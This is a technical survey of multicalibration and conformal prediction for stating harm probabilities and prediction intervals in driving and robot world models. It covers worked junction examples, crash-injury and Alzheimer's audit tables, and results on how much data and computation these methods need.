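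$$\max_{G} \sum_v |B_G(v)| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_v \max_{G} |B_G(v)| .$$

The second is the *swap* error, which is never smaller than the first. After shift 1 in the example, the regime "all" has an error of 0.6 points, entirely in the 2% level set, and "wet" has an error of 0.45 points, entirely in the 5% level set. The ordinary error is the larger of the two, 0.6 points, and the swap error is their sum, 1.05 points.

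Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, show that the algorithms known at the time already achieved the stronger form, because they check every level set separately. The paper also shows that a model has the swap property exactly when replacing its prediction in each level set with the family's best function for that set would not reduce its squared error. In the approximate version, both conditions allow a small error.

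### Does correcting the regimes make a model less accurate?

The termination proof suggests that multicalibration does not reduce accuracy, since every correction brings the model's predictions closer to the true probabilities in squared distance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any existing model can be multicalibrated with at most a small loss of accuracy due to approximation. If the corrections change the predictions a lot, accuracy improves.

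Ye and Li nevertheless find a trade-off between calibration and accuracy. Gaps measured on limited data are partly due to chance, so correcting them adds noise. Their version of the algorithm looks for errors on one part of the data, measures them on another, and stops early. In their simulation, a random forest often had a smaller overall error than a linear model but could still have larger average errors within groups. Choosing the more accurate model would therefore not have removed the need for corrections.

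### How large a gap to allow

Real models satisfy the condition only approximately, and the way a definition measures the error matters a great deal for small regimes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the gap itself. Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Statistical Scope of Multicalibration*, limit the mass times the squared gap, and *Low-Degree Multicalibration* limits the mass times the gap. Suppose each sets its tolerance to the level that allows a gap of 1 point over all cases together. For a regime in which the model gives a single probability, the largest permitted gap is then:

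| Mass of the regime | Limit on the gap | Limit on mass × gap² | Limit on mass × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 point | 2.2 points | 5 points |
| 5% | 1 point | 4.5 points | 20 points |
| 1% | 1 point | 10 points | 100 points |

A limit on mass times gap gives almost no protection to a rare regime. In the worked run, the constant model would have passed this test without any shift, because its mass times gap is 0.6 points both at night and on wet roads. A claim that a model is multicalibrated "to within 1%" therefore means little without the formula used to measure the error.

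Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose the strict version because limiting only the mass times the gap in each level set would let a model use many distinct probabilities, each for very few people, and be wrong about all of them. Their definition still allows exceptions, since a share $\alpha$ of each regime may lie in level sets where the gap is larger than $\alpha$. If the regime is wet nights and $\alpha$ is 1%, the predictions for one wet night in a hundred could have errors of any size.

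A fixed limit on the gap is also too loose for rare harms. In the worked run, dry days kept a stated risk of 2%, twice their true rate, because the remaining gap was within the tolerance. Overstating the risk is the safer error, but the same tolerance also allows a model to understate it. If a model states 0.2%, a tolerance of 1 point accepts an observed rate of 1.2%, six times as high. A test with this tolerance would catch the 5% collision rate on hidden pavements, but not a regime with a rate of 1.1%.

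One remedy is to measure the gap relative to the stated probability. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) describes "proportional" multicalibration, a proposal by La Cava and colleagues that divides each error by the stated probability $v$. A variant divides by $v + \rho$, where $\rho$ is a small constant, so the condition becomes

$$|g| \le \tau\,(v + \rho).$$

Without $\rho$, the allowed gap would be zero when the stated probability is zero. The number of shifts would also have no useful bound, because shifts at tiny probabilities barely reduce the squared distance.

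With $\rho = 0$ and a tolerance of 25% of the stated probability, the worked run would continue. The gap of 0.6 points at 2% is too large, so the algorithm lowers those cases to about 1.4%. This is too low for dry nights and wet days, so the algorithm raises each group back to 2%. A final shift lowers the remaining cases, dry days, from 1.4% to 1%. After these four extra shifts, all four stated risks are exactly right.

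Another option is to scale the tolerance by the standard deviation of a single outcome, $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$. Chance makes the observed frequency in $n$ cases vary by about $\sqrt{v(1-v)/n}$, so a gap equal to the tolerance then takes about the same number of cases to detect at every stated probability. If the tolerance is 1 point at a stated risk of 14%, it is 0.4 points at 2% and 0.13 points at 0.2%. A relative tolerance that is also 1 point at 14% would allow only 0.014 points at 0.2%, which is much stricter but takes far more data to enforce.

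A safety guarantee could also use a smaller tolerance for understated risks than for overstated ones. The termination proof still applies, because it holds for shifts in either direction.

### Passing every test in a family

Multicalibration has a second description, in terms of tests that try to tell the model's world from the real one. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, start from the same imaginary world as Gopalan and Hu, in which a random draw decides each harm with the probability that the model states. A test looks at a case and accepts or rejects it. The model is *outcome indistinguishable* for a family of tests if every test in it accepts about as often in both worlds:

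$$\big|\Pr[A \text{ accepts a real case}] - \Pr[A \text{ accepts a simulated case}]\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every test } A.$$

For example, a test could accept a case if it happens at night and ends in harm. With the constant 2% model, the test accepts 1% of real cases (20% × 5%) and 0.4% of simulated ones (20% × 2%). The difference of 0.6 percentage points is the regime's mass (20%) times its gap (3 points). This product links tests to regimes in general, so a test needs a very small $\varepsilon$ to protect a rare regime.

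How much a test may see determines how strong the condition is. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- **The state and the outcome only.** This is equivalent to multiaccuracy.
- **The model's stated probability for that case as well.** This is equivalent to multicalibration, for a closely related family of regimes.
- **Answers from the model about other states.** A test could ask, for instance, what risk the model would state for the same approach at a higher speed.
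- **The model's full code.**

The last two levels go beyond multicalibration. A model that passes all the tests at these levels always exists, but it may have to be vastly larger than the tests. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should be able to query a model freely, since a record of its past predictions allows only weaker tests. Such access seems especially relevant to a world model, because a planner queries it about many actions that nobody took.

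A model can pass every test in the family and still be wrong, as a constant 30% would be in the second icy world. Dwork and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the harmful states follow a pattern, if no feasible computation can find it. They describe their result as the ability to learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect. How much passing the tests reassures us about safety depends on whether the family contains tests as good as any that a controller or an adversary could use to find the harmful states.

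### Which quantities can be multicalibrated?

So far the model has predicted the probability of one harm, but a safety specification may also limit how bad the harm is, for example by capping the average damage, its variance, or the damage in the worst 10% of cases. Noarov and Roth asked which of these quantities a model can be multicalibrated for.

Their answer is the *elicitable* quantities, under mild conditions and among quantities that change continuously with the distribution. A quantity is elicitable if its true value minimises some loss function on average. The mean is elicitable because it minimises squared error. Quantiles are too, with a loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates at different rates. The same find-and-shift algorithm works for an elicitable quantity, with its loss replacing squared error in the termination proof.

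Calibration pools all the cases with the same predicted value. If two distributions share a value of an elicitable quantity, any mixture of them has that value too. For other quantities, pooling can change the value, so even a perfect model can fail the check. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with the variance, adapted here to stopping distances. Suppose a car always stops in 20 metres on a dry road and in 40 metres on a wet one, and half the roads are wet. The variance is zero in each condition, so a perfect model always predicts zero. But pooling all the cases with a predicted variance of zero gives a mixture of 20s and 40s, whose variance is 100. A model that predicts only the variance therefore cannot be calibrated on dry roads, on wet roads and overall at the same time.

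The same problem affects *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst cases, which banking regulators adopted in place of quantiles for calculating capital requirements. Suppose the damage in state A is always 10, while in state B it is 20 with probability 5% and otherwise zero. In both states, the worst 10% of cases have an average damage of 10. If the two states are equally common and we pool them, the worst 10% consists of the 2.5% of cases with damage 20 and another 7.5% with damage 10, which averages 12.5. A model that correctly estimates 10 for each state would therefore appear to understate the tail risk by a fifth, but raising its estimates to 12.5 would make them wrong in both states.

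The solution is to have the model predict a second quantity too. For CVaR, this is the quantile where the worst cases begin. In the example, the 90% quantile is 10 in state A and zero in state B, so the two states no longer share a level set. Noarov and Roth prove that a model can be multicalibrated for the pair. Their algorithm alternates between correcting the quantile among cases with the same predicted CVaR and correcting the CVaR among cases with the same predicted quantile. The same approach works for variance, with the mean as the second quantity.

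They also show that essentially only means and quantiles can be calibrated on their own among distortion risk measures, a large class that includes CVaR and most of the other tail-risk measures used in finance. Adding companions makes level sets smaller, and Lu and colleagues show that each added companion raises the amount of data needed. Their examples include skewness, which needs both the mean and the variance as companions.

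A specification can often avoid companions by fixing its threshold in advance. For example, the probability of an impact above 30 km/h is the mean of a yes-or-no outcome. The average excess speed above 30 km/h, counting slower impacts as zero, is also a mean. Lu and colleagues note that the average of any fixed function of the outcome can be treated as an ordinary mean, so the original algorithm covers both. If a model is jointly calibrated for both, dividing the average excess speed by the probability gives the average excess speed among impacts above 30 km/h.

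## How can prediction intervals be made to hold in each regime?

Many planners use a world model's predictions without estimating the probability of harm. They compute a range of positions that the car or robot could reach at the next step, and reject any action whose range touches an obstacle. An accepted action can lead to a collision with a known obstacle at that step only if the true position falls outside the range, so the plan's safety depends on how often that happens. A range that misses the true position 10% of the time on average may miss it far more often on a wet road at night.

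Most methods for controlling the miss rate in each regime extend one simple procedure, split conformal prediction.

### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a model predicts a stopping distance $\hat y(x)$ for each state, and we want intervals with 90% coverage, so $\alpha = 10\%$.

1. Train the model on one part of the data and set aside $n$ other cases.
2. Choose a *score* $S(x, y)$ that measures how badly the prediction fits the outcome, such as the absolute error $|y - \hat y(x)|$.
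3. Compute the score of every held-out case and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $q$. With 99 held-out cases, this is the 90th smallest.
5. For a new state, include every outcome whose score is at most $q$. With absolute errors, the interval is $\hat y(x) \pm q$.

If the new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the outcome. This holds for any model, though a bad model gets wide intervals. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives the general result that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, if the scores vary continuously, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

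Using the same threshold for every state is a weakness. If errors are usually larger on wet roads, a threshold that suits the average case is too small there, and more data will not change that. The intervals could meet a 90% coverage target overall and still miss every case in a regime that makes up a tenth of all cases.

### A separate threshold for each regime

The obvious remedy is to sort the held-out cases by regime and find a threshold for each. Vovk and colleagues introduced this method in 2003 as *Mondrian conformal prediction*. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) explains that the name refers to Piet Mondrian's paintings of separate rectangles, because the regimes must not overlap. The ranking argument applies unchanged inside each regime, for any partition that the developers fix before they look at the calibration outcomes.

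The minimum number of held-out cases for a finite interval, such as 19 for 95% coverage, now applies to each regime separately.

The crash-injury study *CHOIR* shows how well this works with plentiful data. It uses police records of 4.04 million crashes in Texas between 2017 and 2023, with one driver sampled from each. Seven models predict the driver's injury on a five-step scale from none to fatal, and the conformal step turns each prediction into a range of adjacent categories meant to include the actual injury level 90% of the time. The study uses about 809,000 crashes for calibration and 810,000 for testing.

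With one threshold for everyone, all seven models had about 90% coverage overall. But each of them covered motorcyclists or unrestrained drivers (those not wearing a seat belt) at 86.8% or less. These are the results for the ordered logit, a standard statistical model for ordered outcomes:

| Regime | Test records | Coverage with one threshold | Coverage with separate thresholds | Categories per set with separate thresholds |
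|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclists | 8,530 | 84.1% | 90.0% | 3.61 |
| Unrestrained drivers | 10,335 | 82.2% | 90.0% | 3.77 |
| Rural roads, limit 55 mph or more | 91,805 | 87.4% | 89.9% | 2.03 |
| All other drivers | 699,412 | 90.5% | 90.0% | 1.42 |

Separate thresholds brought coverage to between 89.8% and 90.7% for every model in every regime. The lowest coverage under a single threshold was 37.4%, for unrestrained drivers. It came from a gradient boosting model whose probabilities were poor because it was trained with extra weight on rare injuries, so the 82% to 87% range is more typical.

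But a set with nearly four of the five categories gives little information about an unrestrained driver's injury. The guarantee also applies only to the regimes in the partition. When the researchers divided the data by speed limit and by day and night instead, coverage for the gradient boosting model on 75 mph roads at 3 a.m. rose from 34% to 85%. But on 30 mph roads at 6 a.m., at the edge of the daytime band, it fell from 95% to 78%.

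Prediction sets can also have good coverage in a regime but poor coverage of harm. With a separate threshold for each regime, the ordered logit's sets missed both of the two worst injury categories in 65% of the crashes that ended in either one. Most drivers escape injury, so sets can leave out severe injury and still contain the actual outcome 90% of the time. Setting a threshold for each injury category instead did not solve both problems. When *CHOIR* tested a version of this on the ordered logit, the average set grew from 1.5 to 3.5 categories, and coverage of unrestrained drivers was only 63%.

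### When a regime has few cases

The smallest regime in the main Texas analysis had 8,386 calibration records, whereas medical studies often have a few dozen. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited forecasts of Alzheimer's disease in two groups of 400 and 658 patients. Two models used data from a single visit to predict biomarkers and cognitive scores 12, 24 and 48 months later. A prediction band counted as correct only if it contained every value measured at the later visit. Before looking at coverage, the researchers named the highest-risk subgroup for each of eight attributes, including age, genetic risk and severity of symptoms.

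The table shows three subgroups from the smaller study, for one of the models and a 95% target. The figures in brackets are band widths relative to a single band for all patients, which the researchers calibrated on a larger pool of data.

| Subgroup | Test visits | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Repaired method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 45 | 95.6% (1.2) | 57.8% (0.7) | 93.3% (1.6) |
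| More severe dementia symptoms | 40 | 87.5% (1.1) | 72.5% (0.8) | 95.0% (1.6) |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 97.1% (1.2) | 92.2% (0.9) | 96.1% (1.2) |

Separate calibration made coverage worse in all three. Each subgroup averaged only about 17 calibration visits at each time horizon. Where the standard method required an infinite band, which is useless to a clinician, the researchers substituted the largest score they had observed. Coverage with $n$ cases is then only $n/(n+1)$, or 83% with five cases and 50% with one. On some rare subgroups the bands shrank to a fifth of the reference width. The substitution caused this collapse, and the Mondrian guarantee would have held with infinite bands.

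Across both studies, both models and two coverage levels, a single threshold fell short of the target coverage for 44% of the high-risk subgroups, and separate thresholds fell short for 71%. The paper's abstract attributes shortfalls in 57 of 68 combinations to the single threshold, but that number probably counts every combination in which at least one of the two methods fell short. Under a single threshold, the shortfall averaged 6.1 percentage points in subgroups defined by clinical risk and zero in those defined by age, sex, education or race.

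To repair the intervals, the researchers reused scores from other rounds of cross-validation, which raised the average number of calibration visits from about 17 to 78. They then calibrated each subgroup separately, but never let its threshold fall below the one for all patients. The resulting intervals reached the target in 91% of the high-risk subgroups, at a median width of 1.2. The formal guarantee is much weaker. Reusing scores this way guarantees coverage of only about $1-2\alpha$, or 80% for a nominal 90% band, and only on average over all patients.

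Pooling also leaves little data for subgroups defined by more than one risk factor. Patients with both the APOE4 gene and more severe symptoms had about 12 calibration visits even after the pooling, and their coverage stayed near 91%, below the 95% target. All these percentages are rough because there were so few test visits. In a group of 40, one visit changes coverage by 2.5 points.

### Regimes that overlap

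Mondrian calibration cannot give separate guarantees for "wet" and "night", because some states belong to both. *CHOIR* avoids the problem with a priority rule, so a motorcyclist on a fast rural road counts only as a motorcyclist. Barber and colleagues used the widest interval among all the regimes that contain the state, which can be very conservative.

Gibbs and colleagues describe a less wasteful approach by Jung and colleagues, in which the threshold is a sum with one term for each regime that contains the state:

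$$q(x) = \sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \beta_G\, \mathbf{1}\{x \in G\}.$$

*Quantile regression* chooses the coefficients $\beta_G$ by minimising the "pinball" loss over the held-out scores:

$$\ell(q, S) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)(S - q) & \text{if } S \ge q, \\ \alpha\,(q - S) & \text{if } S < q. \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ at 10%, the regression penalises a threshold that is a metre too low nine times as heavily as one that is a metre too high. The best constant threshold is therefore the 90% quantile of the scores, and the best sum balances the errors in every regime at once. But the regression fits the held-out scores better than it fits new ones. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, coverage was noticeably too low when the number of coefficients was 5% to 10% of the number of held-out cases.

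Their own method corrects this, and starts from a different way of writing conditional coverage. Let $c(x)$ be the coverage at state $x$. Then $c(x) = 1-\alpha$ at almost every state if and only if

$$E\big[f(X)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in \hat C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } f$$

for which the average exists. To see why, average over the outcomes at each state first. The left side becomes $E[f(X)(c(X) - (1-\alpha))]$, which is zero for every $f$ if coverage is correct everywhere. For the converse, choose $f(x) = c(x) - (1-\alpha)$. The left side is then the average of a square, and it can be zero only if $c(x) = 1-\alpha$ at almost every state.

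No method can usefully guarantee this for every $f$, as the impossibility theorems showed, but one can demand it for a smaller class of functions:

- If the class contains only constants, the condition is marginal coverage.
- If $f$ is 1 inside a regime $G$ and 0 outside, the left side equals $P(X \in G)$ times the error in $G$'s coverage. A class built from such functions therefore requires correct coverage in every regime, whether or not they overlap.
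- Smooth functions that peak at chosen states require correct coverage on average around those states.
- With all functions in the class, the condition is full conditional coverage.

The functions can also represent changes in how often a policy meets each state. The earlier controller raised hidden pavements from 1% to 20% of its approaches, which multiplied the weight of those states by 20 and of all others by about 0.81. This reweighting is a constant plus a multiple of the regime's indicator. If the class contains both the constant and the indicator, coverage holds under the new mix, as long as the distribution of states and outcomes within each regime stays the same.

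To build the prediction set for a new state, the method tries each possible outcome in turn. It adds the new state and that outcome to the held-out cases, refits the quantile regression, and keeps the outcome if its score is at most the fitted threshold. At the minimum of the pinball loss, no small change to the fit in the direction of any $f$ in the class can reduce the loss. If no score lies exactly on its threshold, this implies

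$$\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} f(X_i)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{S_i \le q(X_i)\} - (1-\alpha)\big) = 0.$$

The regression treats all $n+1$ cases alike, so each term has the same expected value, which must be zero. The coverage condition is that the new case's term has expected value zero.

In practice the fitted thresholds pass through some of the scores, and the method counts those cases as covered. This adds a little coverage. For a family $\mathcal{G}$ of possibly overlapping regimes, the result is

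$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\{Y \in \hat C(X) \mid X \in G\} \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,P(X \in G)} \quad \text{for every } G \in \mathcal{G}.$$

The lower bound holds for any distribution, and the upper one needs continuous scores.

With 20 regimes, each with a mass of 1%, and 10,000 held-out cases, the last term is $20/(10{,}001 \times 0.01)$, or about 0.2. For a 90% target the upper bound is then 110%, which does not exclude infinitely wide intervals. With 100,000 cases the term is 0.02, and coverage in each regime lies between 90% and 92%. If the regimes did not overlap, Mondrian calibration with about 100 cases in each would already limit the excess to about 0.01, so the bound for overlapping regimes needs more data to be tight. Excess coverage makes intervals too wide but is never unsafe in itself. A randomised version of the method removes the excess and gives coverage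 of exactly $1-\alpha$.

The method is slower than the alternatives because it needs at least one new regression for every new state. That could matter to a planner that compares thousands of actions at each step. In the Alzheimer's audit, it achieved nearly the same coverage as the repaired method, but its bands were wider for subgroups at clinical risk. For the model in the table, its median relative width at the 95% target was 1.68, compared with 1.42 for the repaired method.

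Correct coverage in overlapping regimes also does not guarantee correct coverage where they intersect. Gibbs and colleagues note that their condition is a form of multiaccuracy, which is weaker than multicalibration. In the junction example, 60% of approaches are on dry days, 20% on wet days, 15% on dry nights and 5% on wet nights. If coverage were 88.3% on dry days, 95% on wet days, 96.7% on dry nights and 70% on wet nights, it would average 90% over all approaches, over nights and over wet roads. The intervals would still miss 30% of outcomes on wet nights. Making "wet night" its own regime fixes this but adds another term to the sum.

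### One calibration set

All the guarantees so far hold on average over both new cases and possible draws of the calibration data. But a developer has only one calibration set, and an unlucky one gives intervals that are too narrow for as long as they are used.

When a regime has its own threshold, set from 100 calibration cases with a 90% target and continuous scores, the chance that its true coverage is below 85% is 5.5%. With 20 separate regimes of that size, the chance that at least one is below 85% is about two in three. With 1,000 calibration cases, a regime's true coverage is almost never below 85%. The Texas study reshuffled its calibration and test records 200 times to measure how much coverage varies. Coverage in the two smallest regimes had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, and no regime ever fell below 88%.

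A *training-conditional* guarantee covers this risk. It states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, the resulting intervals have nearly the right coverage on new cases. Bairaktari and colleagues prove one for overlapping regimes, using a single quantile regression for all new states. Suppose there are $k$ regimes and $\alpha$ is at most one half. With that probability, the error in the coverage of a regime with mass $\mu$ is at most

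$$\frac{C\sqrt{k}}{\mu\sqrt{n}} \;+\; \frac{k}{\mu n} \;+\; \frac{(1-\alpha)\sqrt{2\ln(4/\delta)}}{\mu\sqrt{n}} .$$

The bound holds in every regime at once. $C$ is a fixed constant whose value the theorem doesn't give. The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the best possible rate, while Jung and colleagues' earlier bound of this kind shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/4}$.

The bound is still weak for rare regimes. For a regime with a mass of 1%, a 90% target, $\delta = 5\%$ and 100,000 cases, the last term alone is 84 percentage points. With ten million cases, it falls to 8.4 points. This is the worst case, and the direct calculation above is far more favourable for separate regimes. But a developer who wants a proven guarantee for many overlapping rare regimes from one calibration set would need an enormous amount of data.

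Bairaktari and colleagues' method allows regimes that depend on the outcome as well as the state. They tested it on detecting toxic online comments, with 16 overlapping groups defined by the people mentioned and by whether the comment was toxic. Its coverage was the most accurate of the methods compared when groups averaged more than 500 calibration cases. When they averaged 250, calibrating separately for toxic and non-toxic comments did better, which suggests that using many regimes can make coverage less accurate than using a few when data are scarce.

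### Learning the regimes from what a robot sees

For a robot, the regimes may depend on details of the ground that nobody has listed. In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) use a decision tree to define the regimes. The tree's inputs are the robot's velocity and action and a compressed image of the ground ahead, with each surface labelled by type. The tree divides these inputs into disjoint regimes, and within each one the dynamics model's errors are similar in size. Marques and Berenson build the tree from 70% of the calibration data and set a threshold in each regime from the other 30%, because the Mondrian guarantee is valid only if the two steps use separate data.

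They tested this on a simulated robot that moves across normal and slippery ground. On slippery ground each action and each unit of speed moves the robot 1.3 times as far, but the dynamics model assumes normal ground everywhere. The table gives the range over four maps, with a 90% coverage target. Volumes are relative to the smallest region of the same shape that would achieve 90% coverage.

| Calibration | Coverage, normal ground | Coverage, slippery ground | Volume, normal ground | Volume, slippery ground |
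|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 6% | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| One threshold | 100% | 62–72% | 41–53 | 0.67–0.89 |
| Learned regimes | 91% | 91–94% | 1.0–1.05 | 1.11–1.15 |

The method with learned regimes used calibration data only from the three maps on which it was not being tested. An earlier version, which Marques and Berenson (2024) described in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration*, took the robot's position as one of its inputs, so it needed data from each new place. Collecting that data could mean driving over the ice to locate it. The new method needs the images to distinguish the two surfaces. Without them, its regions on normal ground were about 60 times larger than necessary.

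A more realistic simulation with snow-covered roads gave similar results. Coverage on slippery ground was 90% to 91% with learned regimes and 86% to 93% with a single threshold. The method was not tested on a physical robot. The guarantee assumes that ice in a new place is as slippery as ice in the calibration data, which the simulation ensured by design. It also covers only one step ahead, so the longer plans in the experiments relied on a heuristic. Marques and Berenson report that some settings of the image encoder and the tree produce poor regimes and too little coverage.

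### Who gets the wider intervals?

Protecting a regime with large errors requires wide intervals. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) object that protecting the hardest group can enlarge the prediction sets for everyone, which makes them harder for doctors to use.

This is a serious problem for methods that apply one regime's threshold to others, such as using a single threshold large enough for the hardest regime or taking the widest of several overlapping intervals. It is a much smaller problem for separate thresholds. In the Texas study, the ordered logit's average set had 1.54 categories both before and after separate calibration, because slightly smaller sets for most drivers offset larger sets for others. On the robot's normal ground, separate calibration made the regions at least 40 times smaller.

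The paper that raises this objection proposes a method that avoids fixed groups. The method learns which cases have similar errors and lets them share calibration data. The reported results show smaller differences in coverage between groups without larger prediction sets. But coverage is proven only on average across all cases. How much it improves in a particular regime depends on how accurate the learned pattern of errors is, and a safety case would need separate evidence of that accuracy.

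The width of the prediction regions affects safety as well as convenience. In 30 planning tests on each of the four maps, the robot's planner with learned regimes slowed down on slippery ground and reached every goal without a collision. With a single threshold, the planner never succeeded, because the regions were so large that every candidate plan appeared to end in a collision. It could not distinguish safe plans from unsafe ones, so it just headed for the goal.

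## How much data and computation does multicalibration need?

Given enough data, a learner can multicalibrate a model for any finite family of regimes, and in 2026 theorists worked out how much data that takes. They mostly use the ordinary multicalibration error described above, $\varepsilon$, which adds up mass times gap over the level sets of the worst regime. For a rich family, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ cases, while marginal calibration takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 percentage point, that is a million cases against 10,000. These figures and those below ignore constants and logarithmic factors, except where a formula shows them.

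### From one average to a rich family

Marginal calibration is cheap because a constant forecast achieves it, and estimating one overall rate to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases. A fixed short list of regimes has the same rate. Collina and colleagues, in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, point out that $k$ regimes divide the states into at most $2^k$ cells, one for each combination of regimes that a state can belong to. The learner can simply predict the observed frequency in each cell. Out of $n$ cases, a cell $c$ with mass $m_c$ receives about $n m_c$, so its estimate is off by about $1/\sqrt{n m_c}$. Weighted by mass, the errors add up to at most

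$$\sum_c m_c \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n m_c}} = \sum_c \sqrt{\frac{m_c}{n}} \le \sqrt{\frac{2^k}{n}},$$

which falls to $\varepsilon$ when $n$ reaches $2^k/\varepsilon^2$. For three regimes and an error of 1 point, that is 80,000 cases. For 20 regimes it is ten billion, because there may be a million cells.

Better algorithms avoid this explosion. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, need only about

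$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^3} + \frac{\log|\mathcal{G}|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

cases for a family $\mathcal{G}$. At an error of 1 point, a million regimes would take about 1.14 million cases and a trillion regimes about 1.28 million. Accuracy is expensive, but once a family is rich, further regimes cost very little data.

Collina and colleagues proved that no method can improve on $\varepsilon^{-3}$ in general once the family of regimes grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The family can grow very slowly, since about $\log^4(1/\varepsilon)$ regimes are enough to force this rate.

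The exponent depends on the goal. Lu and colleagues found that predicting $k$ linked quantities, such as a quantile and the CVaR beyond it, requires about $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$ cases for $k \ge 2$. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) studies a weaker goal: calibration over all cases and correct averages in each regime. This goal requires less data, and less still if the model's stated probabilities may be partly random.

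| Goal | Cases needed | $\varepsilon$ = 1 point | $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal calibration, or a fixed short list | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10 thousand | 1 million |
| Calibration overall and correct regime averages, random model | $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ | 100 thousand | 32 million |
| The same, model without randomness | $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$ | 215 thousand | 100 million |
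| Multicalibration | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Multicalibration for a quantile and CVaR | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Multicalibration for mean, variance and skewness | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | 10 billion | 1,000 trillion |

The two rows for the weaker goal assume a family of modest size. With a very large family, its advantage over multicalibration disappears.

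### Why a rich family can cost so much

The proof of the lower bound uses a setting that is simple but hard to learn. In a version with cars, speed takes one of $m$ equally common values, where $m$ is roughly $1/\varepsilon$, and the risk of harm never falls as speed rises. The speeds are grouped into neighbouring pairs. In some pairs both speeds carry the same risk, and in others the faster speed carries a slightly higher risk, by an amount of order $1/m$. The learner knows everything except which pairs differ in risk.

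1. **Low multicalibration error forces accurate predictions.** Errors within a level set can usually cancel. But here risk rises with speed, so a model that gives the same probability to several speeds overstates the risk below some cut-off and understates it above. Collina and colleagues built a small family of regimes whose weighted combinations approximate every such cut-off. If the model is nearly calibrated in all these regimes, its errors cannot cancel much, and its predictions must be close to the true risks on average.
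2. **Accurate predictions reveal the hidden pattern.** The proof uses only patterns that differ from one another in at least an eighth of the pairs. A sufficiently accurate model is therefore closer to the true pattern than to any other.
3. **Finding the pattern takes about $m^3$ cases.** The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with $m$, so identifying one takes an amount of information proportional to $m$. A single case supplies only about $1/m^2$, because the possible risks at each speed are so close together.

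Since $m$ is roughly $1/\varepsilon$, the total is about $\varepsilon^{-3}$. In effect, the family forces the learner to estimate about $1/\varepsilon$ separate risks to within about $\varepsilon$, and each estimate takes $\varepsilon^{-2}$ visits. Knowing that risk rises with speed does not help, because this is true in every candidate world. The argument also works for any range of risks strictly between 0 and 1, so the exponent is the same for rare harms, though the constants differ.

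### Learning while the system runs

A deployed system may have to keep correcting its probabilities as outcomes arrive, and those outcomes may not come from a fixed distribution. Collina, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* that the total error over $T$ predictions must grow like $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case. Existing algorithms match this rate up to logarithmic factors. The average error is then about $T^{-1/3}$, so reaching an average of $\varepsilon$ again takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ predictions.

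The online error compares predictions with actual outcomes, so even a forecaster who knows the true risks has some error. Suppose a million predictions use 100 different probabilities, 10,000 times each. For probabilities near one half, chance alone makes the number of harms at each value differ from the expected number by about 40. Over all 100 values, these differences add up to about 4,000, or 0.4 percentage points per prediction. Using fewer values would reduce the effect of chance but make the predictions coarser.

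A forecaster can slightly improve its marginal calibration by deliberately misstating some probabilities so that errors cancel. Three regimes are enough to prevent this if they may depend on the forecast: predictions well above the true risk, well below it, and close to it. If regimes may depend only on the state, a family of about $\log^3 T$ regimes also prevents it. For a fixed list of regimes that depend only on the state, multicalibration is no harder than marginal calibration, apart from a constant factor, because the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of regimes.

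### Models that give the same answer twice

Until June 2026, every method known to reach the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate produced a randomised model, which can give different probabilities for the same state at different times. Noarov and Roth illustrate the problem with an example, adapted here to two junctions. Half of all approaches are at junction A, where no car ever skids, and half are at junction B, where every car does. At A, the model predicts a risk of 1/3 on two thirds of approaches and a risk of 2/3 on the rest. At B, it does the reverse. Exactly one third of the approaches with a predicted risk of 1/3 are at B, so the model is perfectly calibrated.

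Noarov and Roth object that such models are hard to audit and reproduce and can treat two identical people differently. They would also be hard to use in a safety guarantee. If the limit were 40%, a planner that queried the model repeatedly about B would soon get an answer of 1/3 and could proceed even though a skid was certain.

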